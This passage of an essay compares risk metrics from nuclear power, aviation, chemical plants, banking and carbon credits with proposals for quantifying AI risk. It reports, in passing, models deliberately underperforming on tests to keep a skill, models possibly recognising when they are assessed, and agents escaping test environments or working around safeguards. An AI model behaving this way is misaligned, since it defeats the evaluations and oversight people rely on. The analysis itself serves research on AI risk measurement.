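Suppose a worker's whole body absorbs 3 milligrays of gamma rays, and radioactive dust gives his lungs another 2 milligrays of alpha particles. His dose in millisieverts (mSv) is

(3 × 1) + (2 × 20 × 0.12) = 7.8 mSv

The dust contributes more than half of the total, although it affects only one organ.

The weights, like the value of methane in CO2e, are partly a convention, and experts revise them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection gave the breast a weight of 0.15 in 1977, 0.05 in 1990 and 0.12 in 2007. American rules issued in 1991 used the 1977 weights, much as climate treaties kept old values for methane.

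The linear no-threshold (LNT) model links dose to harm. According to AIP, a physics organisation, the model assumes that extra cancer risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. A common estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, which gives the worker a risk of about one in 2,600.

People can add doses together to estimate total harm only if harm is proportional to dose. If LNT is right, giving 10,000 people 1 mSv each causes the same expected harm as giving 100 people 100 mSv each, about half a death. If small doses are harmless, the 10,000 people may suffer no harm. Carbon budgets likewise depend on warming being nearly proportional to total emissions.

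LNT is very hard to test at low doses. The model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths if 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv. About 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily shift that number by 100.

Critics think the linear no-threshold (LNT) model greatly exaggerates the danger of low doses. In the blog post *Strength of Association*, Hargraves argues that the body repairs damage from radiation received slowly, and proposes a limit of 2 mSv a day. That is 730 times the American limit for the public of 1 mSv a year. Under LNT, a year at his limit would carry a 3.7% chance of fatal cancer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* defends LNT as scientifically established and internationally accepted.

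In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and the rule that exposures must be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The rule follows from LNT because, if every dose does some harm, it makes sense to reduce even doses below the limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping LNT and dropping the rule. Existing dose limits will stay, according to the NRC (2026), and McDermott (2026) reports that the agency expects to finish the new rules within months. The proposal would keep the NRC's estimate of the harm each sievert does but require less effort to prevent that harm.

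Radiation doses can serve all four purposes a number might have in AI policy, including pricing. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a guideline that valued avoiding one person-rem of exposure at $1,000. A rem is a hundredth of a sievert, so at today's estimate of a 5% risk of death per sievert, the guideline implies $2 million per death avoided, in 1983 dollars.

### Aviation's one in a billion

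Designers of large airliners have to show that any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so regulators set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a convenient round number, and gave each an equal share of the target, which is one in a billion.

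Engineers can't directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, because 1,000 aircraft would have to fly non-stop for 114 years to accumulate that many hours. They instead estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors. They must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, which gives some protection against errors in the estimates.

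Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software. A worn pump may fail at random, but a program with a faulty instruction fails every time certain conditions arise, and nobody knows how many faults remain. Developers instead follow stricter procedures for more critical software. Because AI is also software, the lack of a failure rate is a problem for anyone hoping to apply aviation's numbers to AI.

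Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software on each aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had rated this malfunction as less than catastrophic in its safety assessment, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The US regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. A strict limit on catastrophic failures does little good if the manufacturer rates a deadly failure as less severe.

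### Chemical plants and their neighbours

Planners deciding whether to allow homes near a chemical plant often use individual risk, the yearly chance that an accident would kill a person who stayed in one spot. Analysts estimate how often tanks and pipes fail, model how far gas or fire would spread in different weather, and draw lines of equal risk on a map. The Netherlands has long set its limit for homes at one in a million a year.

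A one-in-a-million chance of death is also called a micromort, a term from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The Dutch limit is one micromort a year, while the worker's 7.8 mSv would expose him to about 390 micromorts. At the US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, a micromort is worth $14.20. Micromorts make very different activities easy to compare, but they count only deaths and don't show whether people would die separately or all at once.

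Planners use an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. The Dutch guideline for a site allows accidents that kill ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more once in ten million years. The limit is therefore 100 times as strict for accidents that are ten times as deadly. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar limit for reactors, but measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

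That ratio is a value judgement. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee made a much milder one, proposing a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If that coefficient is an exponent, as is usual, an accident that kills ten times as many people counts as about 16 times as bad. The Dutch rule also gives absurd results for extreme disasters. Extended to a million deaths, it would allow one accident in 10¹⁵ years, far longer than the age of the universe, and no analyst could show that a plant or an AI company met that limit.

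### Banks and their loans

Banking supervisors use risk weights to decide how much shareholders' money a bank needs to absorb losses. Under the international agreement of 1988, mortgages counted at 50% of their value and loans to companies at 100%, so a bank with €100 million of each had €150 million of risk-weighted assets. It needed capital of at least 8% of that, or €12 million.

Those first weights were round numbers that supervisors had negotiated. A second agreement in 2004 let large banks use years of records to estimate how likely their borrowers were to default, but this also gave them an incentive to produce low estimates. The new formula aimed to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. It assumed that the capital needed for a loan didn't depend on what else the bank held. This made loans easy to add up, but the formula could miss the danger of lending too much to one industry.

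Government debt shows how far a risk weight can be from the real risk. Banks in the euro area could give Greek government bonds a weight of zero, so they did not have to hold any capital against the bonds. In 2012, private investors had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value.

### How much of this could AI copy?

Reactors and airliners are bounded systems, in that engineers have a list of the parts and know roughly how operators will use the system. An AI tool that reads chest X-rays in hospitals is fairly close to this, because it does one job for known users. A general-purpose agent is much less bounded, because its developer can't list the tasks customers will give it or even be sure where it will act. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be confined to a test.

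The failure modes of an X-ray tool are also better understood than those of a general-purpose agent. An X-ray tool can miss a tumour or report one that isn't there, and hospitals can count both errors. Much of the risk from a general-purpose agent comes from people who want to cause harm, or from the agent working around its safeguards. Both are closer to sabotage than to equipment failure, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals.

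Data is easier to collect for AI than for reactors in one respect, because a developer can run identical copies of a model thousands of times. But showing that a failure is rare still takes many tests. If a safeguard holds in all n independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Trajectory Labs made 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable alone. That would put the success rate below about one in 2,200 if the requests were independent and typical of what attackers try, but they probably weren't. Companies also replace their models within months, while nuclear engineers can use decades of records for the same kind of valve.

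With the older units, it is also clear who gets hurt and how. The NRC's limit protects a person living near the fence, and the sievert deals mainly with one person's risk of cancer. For AI fraud, a regulator would learn very little by treating the scam messages each person receives as a dose and adding them up, because the harm is nowhere near proportional to the number of messages. A thousand clumsy messages may do no harm, while one convincing call can cost a pensioner her savings.

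Finally, regulators need to be able to check the calculation. The NRC has its own risk models of American plants and uses them to judge inspection findings and accidents. With AI, the developer usually holds most of the evidence. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data were an exception, but METR is a private research group, not a regulator.

Aviation is the best model for AI built into a product with a fixed purpose, such as a medical device or a self-driving car. A regulator can define the failures that matter, collect their rates per scan or per mile, and require that no single error can kill someone. F–N curves would suit published estimates of severe AI harm because they distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. They would show disagreement about the chance of catastrophe but would not resolve it.

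Nuclear power is the best guide for the controls inside a frontier AI company. The NRC regulates core damage because it precedes most of the deaths the agency wants to prevent, and because engineers can work out its frequency from smaller failures. An AI regulator could choose similar events, such as an agent escaping its test environment or a thief copying a model's weights, then ask how often each safeguard against them fails and whether one cause could defeat several at once. The resulting frequency would be rough and wouldn't cover everything people fear from AI, but it could show which safeguard to fix first, which is much of what nuclear analysts use their numbers for.

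The NRC also applies its benchmarks to each reactor separately. A plant with a very low core damage frequency can't sell its extra safety margin to a more dangerous plant the way a power station can sell spare carbon permits. Such a trade would not make the people living near the more dangerous plant any safer.

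## What happens when researchers estimate AI risk as a probability of harm?

Nuclear regulators mostly work with the frequency of core damage, which comes one step before the harm they want to prevent. Some AI researchers want to estimate the harm itself, either in dollars or deaths a year or as the probability of a disaster of a given size. Such an estimate would track harm in a way that compute and capability scores don't, but only if it is roughly right.

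### Limits on risk itself

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

Estimating risk as a probability of harm can help a company treat different dangers consistently. If it instead sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, it may accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing. Writing down a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

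Somebody still has to decide which harms count towards the limit, and over what period. US regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. A limit for AI cyberattacks alone should likewise be stricter than one for every kind of AI harm. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

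An acceptable level of risk is also hard to copy from other industries, because the levels vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much added harm is too much, estimate which test results correspond to that much harm, and then act on the test results. A company could also compare a model's estimated risk with the limit directly, but exceeding the limit might only require the company to notify the regulator or run more tests. They want risk estimates to "inform, but not determine" decisions until the estimates become more reliable.

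### From attackers to dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), led by the research group SaferAI, is one of the first systematic attempts at such estimates. It covers nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to government spies.

Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps and assumed the attacker must complete all of them, much as an event tree follows an accident through a reactor's safeguards. They first used published data and expert review to estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then estimated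 how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete test tasks of a given difficulty.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. The attack has three steps, and AI makes only the last one easier.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% × 40% × 10% = 2% | 50% × 40% × 15% = 3% |
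| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $20 million | $43.2 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles.

Nobody has measured how an AI system's success on test tasks changes the number of criminals or their chance of success. Researchers therefore rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates and their uncertainty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses this method.

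Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to participate. They all worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors, including the separate steps of the attack, and five levels of test difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them together, which gave a range of possible totals.

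This takes experts weeks or months, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

### What the experts and the language model estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they didn't. The increase was largest for fraudulent emails from amateurs. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a government and ransomware attacks on large companies.

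The language model's explanation for the two decreases was that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from its uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI. This can lower an average a great deal. Suppose an attack usually costs $100,000 but has a one-in-100 chance of costing $50 million. The average cost is about $600,000. Leaving out the rare case lowers the estimate to $100,000, although the attack is no less dangerous.

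Both the human experts and the language model worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were indeed much higher, in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

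The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities and about what the hardest test tasks implied. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. When the researchers combined the experts' estimates, the average damage was higher than the damage in at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few extremely costly outcomes raised the average.

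Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help people compare scenarios and decide which defences to improve first.

### How four rough guesses combine

Suppose each of the four factors in the "With AI" column could be about three times too high or too low, giving it a tenfold range of plausible values. The chance of success, for example, could be anywhere from about 1% to 9.5%.

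If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. Each factor's range covers one power of ten, and independent ranges combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 powers of ten

The expected damage then has a hundredfold range, from about $4 million to $430 million a year. If all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, nothing cancels:

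1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 powers of ten

The range is now ten-thousandfold, from about $430,000 to $4.3 billion. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year could be fairly comfortable in the first case but not in the second, even though each factor's uncertainty is the same in both.

Some of the errors probably do go together, because an expert who overrates how useful AI is to criminals will tend to overestimate how many of them use it, how often they attack and how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues allow for this partly by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume the factors are independent. It says this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good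 at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Correcting it takes a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs that could be linked and ten factors form 45.

Even the damage that cyberattackers do without AI is hard to estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to translate companies' differently worded cyber thresholds into expected harm. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. An AI model that added $1 billion of damage a year would raise the central estimate by 0.2%, so nobody could expect to detect it in the yearly total.

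Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights. This is a sensible addition, but the researchers chose the release factors, attack volumes and success rates themselves, and present them as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

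Uncertainty about the total matters much less when choosing between defences. In the invented example, a defence that halves the attackers' chance of completing the last step halves the expected damage, whether that is $4 million or $4 billion. A defence that reduces the damage per success by a fifth reduces the expected damage by a fifth. If the two cost the same, the first is better in either case. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two risk models can give very different totals but rank interventions in the same order.

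### A trial that tested one input

Researchers can sometimes replace a guess with an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

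Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed. The AI group did better at most intermediate steps. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or more than doubled the chance of success.

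The trial also tested expert elicitation, because specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast its results. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. That would have been about nine and 21 people, but only five and four finished. The forecast was less than twice the actual number for the internet group, but about five times the actual number for the AI group. A risk model built on these forecasts would have assumed that AI more than doubles a beginner's chance of success.

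The trial is weaker evidence against a large effect than its headline result suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose a researcher initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% in the second. If she learned only that the result was not significant, she should lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%.

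The pooled estimate is more informative because its interval spans only about a 3.5-fold range, but it would improve a risk model only modestly. If a model has four independent factors, each known within a tenfold range, and a trial narrows one of them to 3.5-fold, the range for the total shrinks from 100-fold to about 66-fold. Even measuring that factor perfectly would leave a 54-fold range.

The results are also specific to the people and AI models in the trial. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Anthropic now treats its Mythos 5.1 model as having reached CB-1, the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and the trial can't show whether that judgement is right.

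### "Low", "High" and "severe"

Developers mostly describe risk in words. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use ratings such as "low". One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance, and another might take it to mean 1 in 10,000. For a disaster that would kill a million people, those readings imply 10,000 and 100 expected deaths.

The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", without quantifying "severe". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They found no cyber threshold in the safety policy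 Anthropic published in February 2026.

Some developers do include numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives several examples:

- Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks.
- Meta refers to software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.
- An early draft of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed the figure.
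- xAI defines a catastrophic misuse as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The first three numbers measure how much a model helps an attacker, and xAI's measures how bad the result would be. None is a probability of harm, so none is a risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues use the term.

When the evidence is poor, a word such as "low" can be more appropriate than a single number. If a company's staff can say only that a risk lies between one in 100 and one in 10,000, publishing "0.1%" would suggest knowledge they don't have. But they could publish the range, which would give readers more information than "low" and let them object if they thought the upper end should be one in ten.

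### Useful estimates or false precision?

The best argument for rough numbers is that they show people where they disagree. Two experts may both call a risk "moderate" even though one expects many small attacks and the other expects a few disastrous ones. Separate estimates of frequency and damage would reveal this difference, and the experts could then look for evidence on the factor they dispute. They could also change one estimate after a new trial without redoing the other.

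Critics worry that a detailed calculation can look more reliable than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that adding detail helps when the data are poor, since every extra step needs another guess. Some also had doubts about using language models as estimators. Estimates of AI's dangers made by AI systems may become less trustworthy if the systems get better at recognising when people are assessing AI.

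The results are also very hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to predict haven't happened. Researchers can still test parts of a risk model, as the biology trial did, or see whether its conclusions change when they vary the inputs. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but an estimate that passes them may still be wrong.

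Assessors can reduce false precision by reporting broad bands instead of exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method that does this and requires assessors to record their reasoning. They work systematically through a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence, and trace possible paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. This should reveal dangers that a short list of familiar attacks would miss.

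Another approach is to ask experts about whole areas of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas, assuming business as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, since $100 billion is only a fifth of the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime.

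Broad questions like these leave less out, but they don't show which step in the reasoning two experts disagree about. The answers are also hard to combine, because the total depends on how the risks are related. If the chance of catastrophe were exactly 10% in each of the 18 areas, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the areas were unrelated, but only 10% if a single event would cause the harm in all 18.

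Missing scenarios are a particular problem for detailed risk models. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different method. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. That isn't certain, because Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve, which would make their estimates too high.

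If an estimate really is a lower bound, it can show that a model exceeds a risk threshold, but not that the model is below it, which a company would need to establish before release.

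## What happens when money or legal duties depend on the number?

A company that has to show that its model's risk is below a limit has a reason to prefer assumptions that make the risk look small. It can choose such assumptions without lying, because several factors in the estimate are uncertain. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England when governments were trying to control inflation through the money supply. He observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control.

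That version is a little too strong. A weight limit for lorries still protects a bridge, because it is hard to meet the limit without carrying less. A target goes wrong when people can improve the number more cheaply than they can improve whatever it stands for. For example, a factory that has to pay for the soot from its chimney could do this in three ways:

- It can change the measurement without changing the harm, by burning cleaner fuel only on days when inspectors visit.
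- It can move the harm outside the boundary, by buying its dirtiest component from a supplier who doesn't have to pay.
- If the government rewards cuts from a baseline, such as this year's soot, it can make this year's soot as high as possible.

### Factories that made more waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in developing countries, gave coolant factories 11,700 credits for each tonne of waste HFC-23 they destroyed (Munnings, Leard and Bento, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, 2016). Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008 (Carbon Pulse, *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 2016).

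Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of coolant a year, along with 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste (3% of the coolant's weight). It can earn about 3.5 million credits a year by destroying the gas. If credits sell for €10 and cost €1 to produce, the profit is about €32 million a year. Halving the waste would cut that profit by about €16 million.

According to a Macmillan textbook, the researcher Michael Wara calculated that in some years companies earned more than twice as much from the credits as from the coolant. Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The amount of coolant they made also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. The factories did destroy the gas they claimed credits for, but they might never have produced some of it without the credits.

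The clearest case comes from two Russian factories in Joint Implementation (JI), the Kyoto scheme for projects in countries with emission targets. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that two projects dropped their safeguards against this kind of gaming in June 2011. Waste gas rose abruptly that quarter, to levels the factories had never reached. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of coolant, not from making more coolant. A third project never had safeguards. Together, the projects received an estimated 28–33 million excess credits for HFC-23 and another waste gas, SF6, or 66–79% of their credits for the periods without safeguards.

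The Chinese and Mexican factories may have done less damage. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 CDM projects whose baselines depended on how much coolant and waste gas the factories had produced up to 2004. Officials announced the programme in 2003, so managers had time to raise production and push up their baselines. But the baselines then stayed fixed while demand for coolant grew, so factories later received no credits for destroying some of the gas they would have produced anyway. Munnings and colleagues conclude that these uncredited cuts nearly cancelled out the unearned credits.

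Their conclusion depends on how much gas the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. Their projections of total emissions from developing countries between 2002 and 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes. A baseline can therefore be unreliable even when nobody manipulates it.

### Credits for changes that never happened

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued so far by the main schemes. About 812 million of these credits probably didn't represent real reductions, leaving about 16% that did. That share was highest for HFC-23 projects, at 68%, compared with 25% for projects to prevent deforestation and 11% for efficient cooking stoves. The studies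 of Chinese wind farms and American forest management found no statistically significant reductions.

The American forest projects show how a baseline can be wrong without anyone falsifying data. Officials often set it at the average amount of carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If the average is 100 tonnes, a landowner whose forest already holds 130 can earn credits for 30 tonnes per hectare without changing anything. Probst and colleagues cite a study that found the owners who joined had already been harvesting less than average for decades. Economists call this adverse selection, because the people who gain most from joining have the least to change.

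More recent evidence on tropical forests casts even more doubt on the credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), a study led by Tom Swinfield at Cambridge, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Yet four in five projects did protect forest, and nine accounted for much of the excess, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

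Forest projects can also push harm outside their boundaries, which carbon specialists call leakage. If a project stops loggers from clearing 1,000 hectares and they clear 600 hectares next door instead, the project saves only 400. Most of the studies that Probst and colleagues combined didn't measure leakage, so the share of reductions that were real could be lower than 16%.

### Permits that nobody needed

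Under JI, a country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued. This safeguard should have made false credits harmless. Suppose a country has 100 allowances and emits 100 tonnes. If it sells ten false credits, it has 90 allowances left and must cut its emissions by ten tonnes. The buyer emits ten tonnes more, so the world total stays the same.

Now suppose the country has 150 allowances and still emits only 100 tonnes. After selling the same ten credits, it has 140 allowances and doesn't need to cut anything. The buyer still emits ten tonnes more, so the world total rises by ten.

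Russia and Ukraine were in this position, because their targets allowed far more emissions than their economies produced after the Soviet Union collapsed. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of JI's 872 million credits were unlikely to represent reductions that wouldn't have happened anyway, and that about 95% came from countries with a significant surplus. The scheme may have increased global emissions by 600 million tonnes compared with countries meeting their targets at home. Calel (2011), in *Climate change and carbon markets*, notes that critics made a similar complaint about the EU's early oversupply of permits.

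### Banks that estimated their own risk

Under the 2004 banking rules, large banks could reduce the capital they had to hold by estimating a lower risk of default. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. The banks' models systematically predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than those under the old one, yet borrowers defaulted on them more often.

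The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. Its absence from the figures the banks gave regulators is therefore hard to explain as an honest modelling error.

In 2017, banking supervisors agreed on an output floor, which stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. The floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but it also penalises a bank whose loans really are unusually safe.

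### What has happened with AI so far

Few legal duties or payments have depended on AI numbers for long, so some kinds of gaming are still only predictions.

| Possible behaviour | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|
| Keeping a model just under a compute threshold | Predicted |
| Moving work to stages that nobody counts | The shift has happened, but mainly for technical reasons |
| Training or choosing models to do well on benchmarks | Documented |
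| Performing worse when being tested | Documented in experiments, but not as a company's strategy |
| Reporting fewer incidents to avoid penalties | Predicted |
| Choosing a favourable baseline | Predicted |

If developers were avoiding a compute threshold, an unusual number of models would probably sit just below it. Economists find tax avoidance by looking for a similar cluster of people who report incomes just under the level where a higher rate begins. But the developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish the figures outsiders would need to check this.

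The move from pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference would have happened without any threshold, because it made models better.

Companies already game benchmarks when they have only publicity to gain. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, with a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. It released a different version to the public, which ranked far lower. If a legal duty applied above a certain score, developers would want a low score on that test, while still wanting a high one for their advertising.

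Models can also do worse on a test without the developer intending it. In 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found that some models deliberately scored lower in arithmetic after reading that they would lose the skill if they scored high. Nobody seems to have shown that a company has arranged for a model to do this to avoid regulation, but carmakers offer a worrying precedent. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test.

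A fine for each reported incident would also reward poor monitoring, because a company could keep its count low by not looking very hard for incidents.

Baselines would matter if governments handed out compute permits according to past use. Developers would have a reason to use as much compute as possible before the scheme began, much as coolant factories could raise production before 2004. Christoph mentions auctioning permits, which would avoid this problem. Baselines also matter when a company measures how much its model adds to a criminal's abilities. The increase will look smaller if the comparison group can use last year's AI models than if it has only the internet.

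### Is using less compute a real improvement?

If Heim and Koessler are right that training with less compute generally produces a weaker model, a company that changes its plans to stay under a compute threshold has partly done what the regulator wanted. That would make compute a much better target than HFC-23 credits, which a factory could earn by making more of the gas.

How much capability the developer gives up depends on how far above the threshold it planned to go. Suppose it planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cuts the run to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up for the cut in about 40 days. If the developer had planned to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, catching up would take about 11 months.

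Heim and Koessler describe better algorithms as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention. That distinction is fair when judging a developer's conduct, but a model that reaches the same dangerous ability with fewer operations is just as dangerous, whether or not anyone meant to avoid the law.

Their argument also works only if the count includes every stage that makes a model more capable. If it covers only pre-training, as they prefer, a developer could shift resources from pre-training to reinforcement learning and end up with an equally capable model and a lower official total. The EU's broader count prevents this, but only for work done before release.

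I think the argument holds best for a compute threshold that only triggers testing. A developer who cuts a training run by a sixth to avoid testing probably hasn't reduced the risk much, but the regulator misses only a borderline model. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to find ways around the count, because avoiding the cap could be worth billions.

### What carbon markets and banks did about it

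All carbon projects had auditors, but the auditors didn't reliably catch errors. The original documents for the two Russian projects stated that the factories had already been destroying some of their HFC-23, which should have lowered the number of credits. The revised documents stated that they hadn't. One auditing company confirmed the first version and another confirmed the second. Some monitoring reports showed a factory burning more HFC-23 than it had produced, and the auditor didn't notice.

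Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that oversight by the country hosting a project isn't enough by itself. For AI, independent verification would need testers the developer doesn't choose, tests it hasn't seen, and access to its logs. Christoph adds random audits with escalating penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying.

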